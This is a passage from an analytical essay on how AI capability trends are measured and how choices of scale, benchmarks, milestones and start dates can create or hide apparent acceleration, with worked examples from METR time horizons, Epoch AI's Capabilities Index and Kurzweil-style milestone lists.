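Compounding can also make smooth progress look like a jump. In 2022 researchers reported *emergent abilities*, which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, at sizes nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of three-digit addition. GPT-3 models failed at it until they suddenly succeeded at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

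*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a different explanation. The addition tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets a five-token answer right with probability about $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 points, the score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls by half a token at each step.

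"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. When only exact answers counted, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. When the score was the number of wrong tokens, both abilities improved smoothly. Testing the models on more problems also removed the jump. A small model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions, so it takes a longer test to show that its ability is above zero.

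Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks with 39 preferred scoring rules. Two of those rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade with no partial credit, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in an earlier survey. The team also created apparently emergent abilities in image models by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is a fair point for someone who needs a correct sum, since a model's usefulness to them may well jump while its accuracy per token rises smoothly. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the explanation doesn't predict which measure will jump, or when. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps also occur on continuous measures.

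Later work supports Tamkin to some extent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) looked at MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, and replaced accuracy with continuous measures such as the probability a model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time in a small model. Scoring rules therefore explain many sudden abilities, but probably not all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

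These experiments compare models of different sizes rather than models released at different dates, but the lesson also applies to milestones. A first success at a task is an all-or-nothing score. Successive systems may get five, then seven, then nine of ten steps right, but a list of first successes will show no progress until one gets all ten.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon turns successes and failures into a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

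1. Time people on the tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 took seconds, 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 were eight-hour machine learning projects. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it.
2. Run each model on every task about eight times, and count each attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, human performance sets the pass mark.
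3. Fit a logistic curve for each model, which gives its chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is $h$, the time horizon.

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6 is predicted to succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though the two doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 and 207 days respectively.

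The simple compounding formula predicts a smaller gap, about threefold. The difference is likely because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

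The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On a few problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If contractors were slower by the same factor on every task, using their times instead of the maintainers' would shift the trend on a log scale without changing its slope. If the factor varied with the length of the task, the slope would change too.

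Kwa and colleagues found a possible example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source programs. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. The SWE-bench Verified annotators seem to have underestimated the length of the easiest tasks most. That would make weaker models' horizons too short and later growth too steep.

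The same problem may affect METR's longest tasks. In a January 2026 METR post, one of the method's main authors pointed out that most of these tasks had no timed human attempts. A consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025. He also wrote that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

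METR has too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably. On its page, last updated in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, though it has changed its task set before. A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure, because it would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. A system that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of any length would have an infinite 50% horizon, so the horizon could also rise sharply without any unusual change on a log-odds scale.

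### How Epoch AI fits the Capabilities Index

The ECI starts with scores from many benchmarks instead of human times. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big).$$

Each benchmark has its own slope $\alpha$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When a model's capability $C$ equals the benchmark's difficulty $D$, the predicted score is 50%. $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together by minimizing the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. Their main analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

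Putting model capability and benchmark difficulty on a shared scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 4 would score 98% and 73%. The hard test separates the two models more clearly, by 46 percentage points compared with 10 on the easy test.

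The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on that scale but 150 on the published ECI, because Epoch AI chose different reference points. Saying "GPT-5 is 10% more capable" is therefore meaningless on this scale. Comparing the sizes of two gains can still make sense, provided the assumed curve is right.

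The same three estimates look very different in different units. The table shows Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for GPT-4, o1-mini and GPT-5, with the other rows calculated from their formulas. The hard test is hypothetical, with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. The last column divides the yearly gain from o1-mini to GPT-5 by the yearly gain from GPT-4 to o1-mini.

| Unit | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
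|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score on WinoGrande | 83% | 90% | 93% | 1.0 |
| Capability | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Predicted score on the hard test | 20% | 30% | 41% | 1.8 |
| Predicted time horizon, in minutes | 4 | 30 | 181 | 9.7 |

On the old benchmark progress looks steady, and in minutes it looks almost ten times as fast as before. (Three models can't establish a change of pace in any unit.)

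The ECI's equal steps come from the assumption that scores follow an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, so there is little reason to prefer either based on fit. With the S-curve, going from 50% to 73% on one benchmark is the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, but with the straight line the first gain is about one and a half times the second. The choice of curve matters most for the gap between two neighbouring models. Over several years its effect is probably smaller, because models move through the middle range of many different benchmarks.

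A single number also hides differences in skill. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can locate photographs. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects both the ranking and the measured pace of progress. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out random benchmarks, their estimate of progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. The method uses only the average score on each benchmark, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

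Developers might also train their models to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about two and a half months of progress at the measured pace, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The objection that scores have no natural unit

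A more basic objection to capability charts is that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Imagine a language exam with many questions about everyday conversation and few about literature. A student's score might rise by 30 points in the first year and 10 in the second, even if she learned just as much in both. A different choice of questions could reverse the pattern.

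Suppose that $x$ is true capability and that a test reports $y = f(x)$, where $f$ always rises but may bend. Then the curvature of the score over time is

$$y'' = f'(x)\,x'' + f''(x)\,(x')^2 .$$

If true progress is steady, $x''$ is zero and only the second term remains, so the score accelerates or slows down wherever the test's scale bends. We can't tell from $y$ alone whether a change in the score's pace comes from true progress or from the scale.

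Hours are a more familiar unit than benchmark points, but they give odd results as a measure of capability. METR's central time-horizon estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept the first description, which suggests that they don't think of capability as proportional to hours. The choice of unit also matters when fitting an S-curve to time horizons.

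The objection also weakens one of the better arguments for an acceleration in 2024, that the ECI and the time horizon both show signs of it. Each measure combines easier tests with harder ones. METR's set includes tasks that take seconds and much longer ones, and the ECI includes older and newer benchmarks. If scores on the harder tests rise more steeply with capability, and the fitted curves don't fully account for this, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach those tests.

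Compounding is a reason to expect such a difference if long tasks are chains of short ones. Kwa and colleagues assume a single slope for both kinds of task, although they noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between them. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so it should be less vulnerable, but it still assumes that all the curves have the same basic shape. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so adding them could have tilted the index towards those skills.

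This explanation is plausible but unproven. It implies that the two measures are not fully independent, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between two unrelated measures.

Defenders of the charts reply that some units have a meaning outside the test. An employer can understand what it means for a model to complete a two-hour task, or a freelance job that pays $500, without a theory of intelligence. But measuring tasks by time and by money can give different results. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate, and the METR author could not explain why. He also cautioned that doubling the time horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate.

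Defenders also point to agreement across measures. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. This agreement makes it unlikely that the trends come from one badly designed test, but it doesn't show which unit is right.

Finally, predicting new data can make a scale more credible. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend for 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, agreed with the longer trend back to 2019. Extending the trend in Ho and colleagues' estimates from September 2024 gave values for the following year that were only slightly too low. Successful forecasts are good evidence that a pattern is real, but they can't show that its steps are equal amounts of capability, because the same forecast can be expressed in doublings or in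 hours.

The replies work best for claims with a stated unit. New results could contradict the claim that "the software tasks that models can complete double in length every seven months." The objection applies in full to "AI capability is accelerating," because it has no stated unit.

### Choosing a scale before seeing the curve

Anyone who tries several scales and keeps the most striking one can find a bend in almost any trend. Choosing the scale first makes this much harder:

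1. Write down what the answer is for. To find out how much of a job a model can do alone, use the length or value of the tasks it completes. To find out how often someone must correct it, use errors.
2. Find the real floor and ceiling, including the score from guessing and the share of faulty questions. Set aside results close to either one, where small differences are mostly noise.
3. For percentages, use log-odds unless there is a reason not to. Log error suits cases where the cost comes from mistakes. Raw percentages suit cases where every success is worth the same, such as the share of customer requests that a system resolves.
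4. If a task has many steps, record partial credit as well as complete successes.
5. If the measure joins several tests, plot each of them separately too, and check whether the pace changes where one takes over from another.
6. Decide which result would count as acceleration or slowing, and name one or two other reasonable scales for a check. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* shows how this works. AlexNet, the program behind the 2012 jump on ImageNet, mislabelled 16.4% of the images, when every entry in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts measured the jump in the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and on none of them did it exceed ten years of progress at the earlier pace. If a bend appears on one scale and vanishes on the others, the conclusion should name the scale.

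## Choosing the milestones: how favourable examples create a trend

Even on a fixed scale, the choice of points can make one data set support opposite claims. The 13 record reasoning models on the ECI gained about 14 points a year. Three of them (o1, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) seem to show the pace more than doubling. Another three (o1-mini, o3 and GPT-5 Pro) seem to show it collapsing:

| From | To | Gain | Days | Points a year |
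|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-5 Pro | 7.62 | 294 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.42 | 198 | 21.1 |
| o1-mini | o3 | 10.42 | 216 | 17.6 |
| o3 | GPT-5 Pro | 3.23 | 174 | 6.8 |

Each rate is the gain divided by the number of days and multiplied by 365, so the first is 7.62 ÷ 294 × 365 = 9.5. All four rates are correct, and all the models set records.

The trios mislead because record models scatter around the trend. If the true pace is $b$ and two models lie $e_1$ and $e_2$ points above the line, the pace between them appears to be

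$$b + \frac{e_2 - e_1}{\Delta t}.$$

In the first trio, o1 is 1.65 points above the line that Epoch AI fitted, GPT-5 Pro is 2.15 below it and GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.58 above it. This high, low, high pattern makes any steady trend look as if it sped up. The low middle point distorts both rates, reducing the first and raising the second. The second trio runs low, high, low, which has the opposite effect. Short intervals increase the distortion because the formula divides the scatter by the time elapsed.

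Three milestones can be chosen from thirteen models in 286 ways. Even with the first and last models fixed, the choice of the middle one can determine whether progress appears to slow down or speed up. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the rate falls from 22.9 to 13.4 points a year if o1 is the midpoint, but rises from 12.8 to 18.2 if GPT-5 Pro is. Of the eleven possible midpoints, three show a clear slowdown, three show a clear speed-up, and five give rates within half a point of each other.

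The choice of milestones can create a misleading trend even when nobody is cheating. People remember the models that amazed or disappointed them, and those are often the ones furthest from the trend line.

### Where the trend starts

The start date can matter as much as the midpoint. METR gives three doubling times for the time horizon, depending on the earliest model it includes:

| Models from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
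|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three could be fair descriptions if growth did speed up, because a longer window averages slow years with fast ones. But a later start also leaves fewer models, which makes the estimated rate less certain. METR noted a possible speed-up from 2024 in its original report, when only six data points supported it. A reader's post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, took the newer figures as confirmation, although its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

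Starting a trend line at an unusually high point makes it flatter. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, which rises by 6.4 points a year, begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 scored about three points above that line, and no model in the series beat it for almost a year. A line through the other nine models rises by 10.8 points a year. With that line, reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast as models without reasoning, instead of 2.2 times as fast.

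There is a good case for keeping GPT-4. Epoch AI judges it the first genuinely frontier model in the standard data set, and leaving it out would hide a year in which the record barely moved. But the size of the apparent speed-up depends heavily on that one model. (Whether the pace changed at all needs a proper test, which must also allow for the search for a good date to split the data.)

The same thing can happen within one company's models. Google's best reasoning score rose by 13.4 points a year from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in January 2025, to Gemini 3.7 Flash, in August 2026. Starting the trend ten weeks later, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowers the rate to 9.1 points a year.

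### Counting only records

Using record models is a sensible way to follow the frontier, but one side effect is that records come more often when companies release more models. Even if the field made no progress and each new score were a random draw from the same distribution, the tenth release would have a one-in-ten chance of setting a record. On average, there would be about three records in the first ten releases and five in the first hundred.

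More releases also raise the record. Suppose the scores of a year's models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points. The best of 10 models will be about 7.7 points above the average, and the best of 40 about 10.8. Quadrupling the number of releases therefore adds about three points to the record, more than a fifth of a year's progress at the recent pace, even if the typical model is no better. Users do get a better top model, but better methods don't explain the whole gain.

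The number of records is a particularly poor measure of pace. The record score rose at almost the same yearly rate from o1-mini to GPT-5 as from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, even though new records became 50% more frequent. The average time between records fell from 66 days to 44, but the average gain per record also fell, from 2.7 points to 1.8.

A list of records also leaves out the time since the last record, which can make progress look faster. Epoch AI's data run to 1 September 2026, but the last record in them is from 9 June. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell just short of it, with 161.06 and 161.59 points. From o1-mini to the last record, the frontier rose by 14.9 points a year, but the rate falls to 13.1 if the period is extended to 1 September. The difference is larger for the period since GPT-5, where the rate falls from 14.9 to 11.7.

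Neither end date is quite fair. Ending at the last record leaves out the wait since then, while ending during the wait counts it without the record that follows. The record had moved again by November, so the summer lull was weak evidence about the long run. One remedy is to write down the best score so far on the first day of every month, whether or not it has changed.

A model can also be missing from METR's time-horizon trend because METR has limited capacity and doesn't measure every release.

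### Counting only solved benchmarks

A popular type of chart shows AI reaching human level on successive benchmarks in less and less time. Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew a well-known version in 2021 and updated it at Contextual AI in 2023, in *Plotting Progress in AI*. They note that scientists and publications, including *Science*, had used the original as a quick way to demonstrate accelerating progress.

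If such a chart includes only benchmarks that models have already solved, the times will shrink even when nothing is speeding up. Suppose researchers publish new benchmarks every year, and each takes between 1 and 10 years to solve, with every whole number equally likely. Someone who looks back at the end of 2026 will find this:

| Year of release | Share solved by 2026 | Average time to solve, solved ones only |
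|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100% | 5.5 years |
| 2018 | 80% | 4.5 years |
| 2020 | 60% | 3.5 years |
| 2022 | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 20% | 1.5 years |

The average falls from 5.5 years to 1.5, although new benchmarks are exactly as hard to solve as old ones. A benchmark from 2024 can appear in the last column only if it was solved within two years, so the slower ones are missing because they are still unsolved.

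The fix is to compare every group over the same length of time. In this example, 20% of the benchmarks from each year are solved within two years, which correctly shows no acceleration. Unsolved benchmarks should stay in the data, recorded as "longer than two years" or however long they have lasted so far. Medical researchers record survival times in the same way for patients who are still alive at the end of a study.

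Kiela and colleagues did include BIG-Bench Hard in their update, a test on which models still scored well below people. They also described the curves for a newer, harder group of benchmarks as slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tasks. Models had saturated GLUE within a year and SuperGLUE even faster.

But their scale involves another choice, because it sets the best result in each benchmark's original paper at −1 and human performance at 0. If people score 90%, a rise from an original result of 60% to 75% covers half the distance to human performance, and so does a rise from 80% to 85%. A benchmark that starts close to human level can therefore have a very steep curve after a small improvement, and a run of such benchmarks would look like rapid progress.

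### How many benchmarks are saturated

Whether solved benchmarks are typical depends on how many benchmarks remain unsolved. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark *saturated* when its results no longer reliably distinguish the best models from one another and the top score is close to the apparent ceiling.

They measured this from the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$:

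$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}} .$$

$S$ is near 1 when the gap between the two models is small compared with the noise in their scores, and near 0 when the gap is large. To keep test length from dominating the result, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%. $S$ is then 0.48 on a test with 10,000 questions and 0.86 on a test with 400, which they class as moderate and high respectively.

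Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation ($S$ of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an $S$ of at least 0.9. A chart of only saturated benchmarks would therefore leave out about half of the set. A chart of only *solved* benchmarks would probably leave out more than half, because $S$ is also high when the top models are bunched together at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and admit that it is often hard to tell apart from saturation.

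Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, though only eight of the benchmarks had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, as the example with 400 and 10,000 questions shows.

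Selection affects these figures too. Akhtar and colleagues took most of their benchmarks from developers' own reports between January 2022 and November 2025, keeping only those that appeared in at least five reports. They then added highly cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, and they acknowledge that widely used benchmarks may be over-represented. Developers may also stop reporting an old benchmark once every model does well on it. The old benchmarks still in use would then be the more durable ones, which could explain why age mattered so little.

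### Changing the test set

Saturated benchmarks need replacements, which can change the trend. For example, METR published a revised version of its time-horizon measurements in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had timed human attempts.

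The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 to 89. No AI system had changed. Estimates for old models went down and estimates for recent ones went up, which made the line between them steeper:

| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
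| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The 25-fold improvement from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 becomes 61-fold on the new tasks, so the doubling time between the two releases drops from 188 days to 148.

METR also switched to different testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because some of the others were no longer available and the rest had been far from the frontier when they came out.

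The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the long trend is robust. METR had no new measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined its old estimates for those models with new ones for later models.

The revision was reasonable, since METR needed more long tasks and the new estimates mostly fall within the old margins of error. But a reader who saw 165 days in one chart and 131 in a later one could easily conclude that AI progress had sped up. To avoid this, anyone who changes a test set should run the same models on both versions and publish both trends, as METR did for the models it could still test.

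### Kurzweil's countdown and Modis's lists

Long before these benchmarks existed, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used milestones to argue that all change was accelerating. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted a profound transformation of human capability around 2045. Its chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events from the origin of life to the computer, with the time between each event and the present on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

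A central set of data in the book came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis collected 15 timelines of the most important turning points in the universe's history, 302 entries in all, and looked for clusters of dates (Modis, 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). The clusters gave him 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

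Modis acknowledges the weaknesses in his data. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a homework assignment posted online by a biology professor. Each date is an average over a cluster of events, so the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is dated too recently, at 55 million years ago. In his original 2002 article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis had already warned that such lists may carry personal biases that depend on the investigator's knowledge and speciality.

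The more serious problem is that a list can produce Kurzweil's straight line without any acceleration in the events themselves. A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, works through the reason. Someone who wants to cover billions of years and still include familiar recent events will naturally use a timeline marked in powers of ten, and will tend to spread the events evenly along it. Each event is then some fixed factor $r$ times as long ago as the next one. If event $i$ happened $t_i$ years ago, then

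$$t_{i+1} = \frac{t_i}{r}, \qquad t_i - t_{i+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) t_i .$$

The time to the next event is proportional to the time before the present. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log(\text{time to next event}) = \log t_i + \log\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right),$$

which is a straight line with a slope of 1 on log-log axes. With $r = 10$, for example, the events happened 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago, and the gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. The calendar date of "the present" appears nowhere in the derivation. A list-maker in 1600 or 1800 who spaced events in the same way would have drawn the same line, pointing at 1600 or 1800.

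Fading memory has the same effect even if nobody draws a timeline. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, but the chance that one makes the list is proportional to $1/t$, so an event twice as long ago is half as likely to appear. The expected number of listed events between $a$ and $b$ years ago is

$$\int_a^b \frac{k}{t}\,dt = k \ln\frac{b}{a},$$

where $k$ is a constant. This depends only on the ratio of the two ages. The period from 100 to 1,000 years ago will get as many entries as the period from 1 billion to 10 billion years ago.

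Modis's list comes close to that. The eight powers of ten between 10 billion and 100 years ago contain 3, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 3 and 3 milestones, while the two more recent powers of ten contain only one each. The gaps between milestones fit less closely. The 2006 post found that a simple proportional relationship explained about 70% of their variation.

Events that really did speed up towards a date near 2000 could leave the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that the acceleration is an illusion. If the acceleration is real, a list made in an earlier century should also point to a date near 2000, whereas memory bias would make it point to the time it was made. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. This is a thought experiment, but actual lists from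 earlier centuries could test the idea. Kelly goes too far when he writes that any log-log graph will show a singularity now, because events listed at regular intervals of 100 years would give a flat line.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum raised a different objection, that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When Drum extended the line to the previous month, it implied a major new invention roughly every week. Kurzweil replied that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, and that this one was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the extension, since a log scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. But the chart is then only evidence of past acceleration, and a biased list of milestones would produce the same chart.

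Schmidhuber raised a similar doubt about such lists in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), asking whether the apparent speed-up was a by-product of how people allocate memory to past events. After someone told him that he should have included Facebook, Modis himself ended his 2012 chapter with the thought that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern. Korotayev, however, thinks the regularities in such series are real, but reads the supposed singularity as an inflection point, after which change will slow.

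Even the failure of a forecast from such a list is hard to establish. Modis had fitted two curves to his milestones. The exponential put the next one in 2009 and implied one every six days by 2022, while an S-curve put the next one in 2033. In a later update, Modis wrote that the exponential should have produced three cosmic milestones by then and that none had appeared, but he also decided what counted as a milestone. By 2025, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he was using a new list of 14 milestones. The latest was AI, which he considered comparable in importance to the internet, and he expected the next around 2050.

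### A list that showed innovation declining

Milestone lists have also supported the opposite conclusion. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used a published history of science and technology that lists 8,583 important events. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. A smooth curve through the results peaked in 1873. The curve implied that by 2024 innovation per person would fall below the best rate of the Dark Ages, and that humanity had already reached 85% of the economic limit of technology.

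Much of the decline in Huebner's rate comes from dividing by population. According to his fitted formula, the number of important events rose from about 26 a year in 1900 to 36 a year in 2000. The world's population almost quadrupled over the same century, so the rate per billion people fell from about 16 to 6. A historian who gave every decade roughly the same number of pages would produce a falling rate per person in any century when the population grew.

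Huebner accepted that the choice of events was subjective but argued that a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same criteria throughout, which is hard to do across more than five centuries. He noticed one inconsistency himself, 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, and pointed out that removing minor improvements like these would make the recent decline steeper. The usual bias towards recent events would also make the decline look smaller, so it can't be the cause.

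As a check, he looked at US patents per head of the US population, which don't depend on a historian's judgement. This rate also peaked early, in 1916. But according to Reason (2005), it had halved by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. Data ending in 1985 would therefore show a long decline, even though the rate grew by 50% over the next 14 years.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) collected replies to Huebner for *New Scientist*. Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to the 28 milestones behind Kurzweil's own argument. John Smart, who studied accelerating change, thought that innovation was moving out of sight, into the computing behind products such as cars. Huebner answered that if the people who chronicle technology don't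 notice something, it is probably minor. Neither claim is easy to test with a list of events that people did notice. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) suggested that the share of people who produce innovations was shrinking, which would make total population the wrong number to divide the count of innovations by.

Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, made the most useful suggestion, which was to track specific capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, instead of important events. He noted that some capabilities have grown exponentially and some have not. This method avoids the question of which events count as important, but it still requires choosing which capabilities to track.

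### Repeating the analysis under other rules

The first safeguard is to write down the inclusion rule before plotting anything. The rule should be specific enough for a stranger to apply and get the same list, for example "every reasoning model that beat all earlier ones on the ECI when it came out". The start date also needs a reason that doesn't come from the curve. A rule such as "the important models" is inadequate because two people could choose different models, and it gives no reason for the start date.

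It also helps to list the misses, meaning results that qualified for consideration but fell short. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and scored 5 points below o1, which was already two months old. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April, scored almost 12 points below the record. Without the misses, readers can't tell whether one release in three advanced the frontier or one in thirty, though if they see only the misses they will think that progress has stopped. For benchmarks, this means listing the unsolved tests alongside the solved ones, with the time each has lasted.

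Then the analysis should be repeated under other defensible rules. For the reasoning models on the ECI, the results are:

| Rule | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Line fitted to all 13 record models | 14.2 |
| Line fitted to the records without OpenAI's "pro" versions | 13.2 |
| First record to last record | 14.9 |
| First record to 1 September 2026 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI's own records only | 15.6 |
| Anthropic's own records only | 16.1 |
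| Google's own records only | 13.4 |

The company figures run from each company's first reasoning model to its latest record in the data. OpenAI's "pro" versions are worth checking separately because they set five of the 13 records, and most other companies had no obvious equivalent.

The rates run from 13.1 to 16.1 points a year, a much narrower range than the 6.8 to 21.1 from the two trios. The estimate of about 14 points a year therefore doesn't depend on one favourable choice of models, at least within this index and period. But all seven rules use the same benchmarks, so their rates could agree even if there were a problem like the one METR found when it changed its tasks.

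## How precisely a few points fix the rate of progress

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, five reasoning models had set records on the ECI. A straight line through their scores rises by 14.4 points a year. By June 2026 there were 13 such models, and the line through all of them rises by 14.2. So the early estimate was close, but nobody could have known that at the time. Five points with that much scatter fit a true rate anywhere from about 7.6 to 21.2 points a year. (Both lines use the scores that Epoch AI calculated in September 2026.)

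### The standard error of a slope

The usual way to draw a trend line is *least squares*, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If model $i$ came out at time $t_i$ with score $y_i$, and $\bar t$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, the slope is

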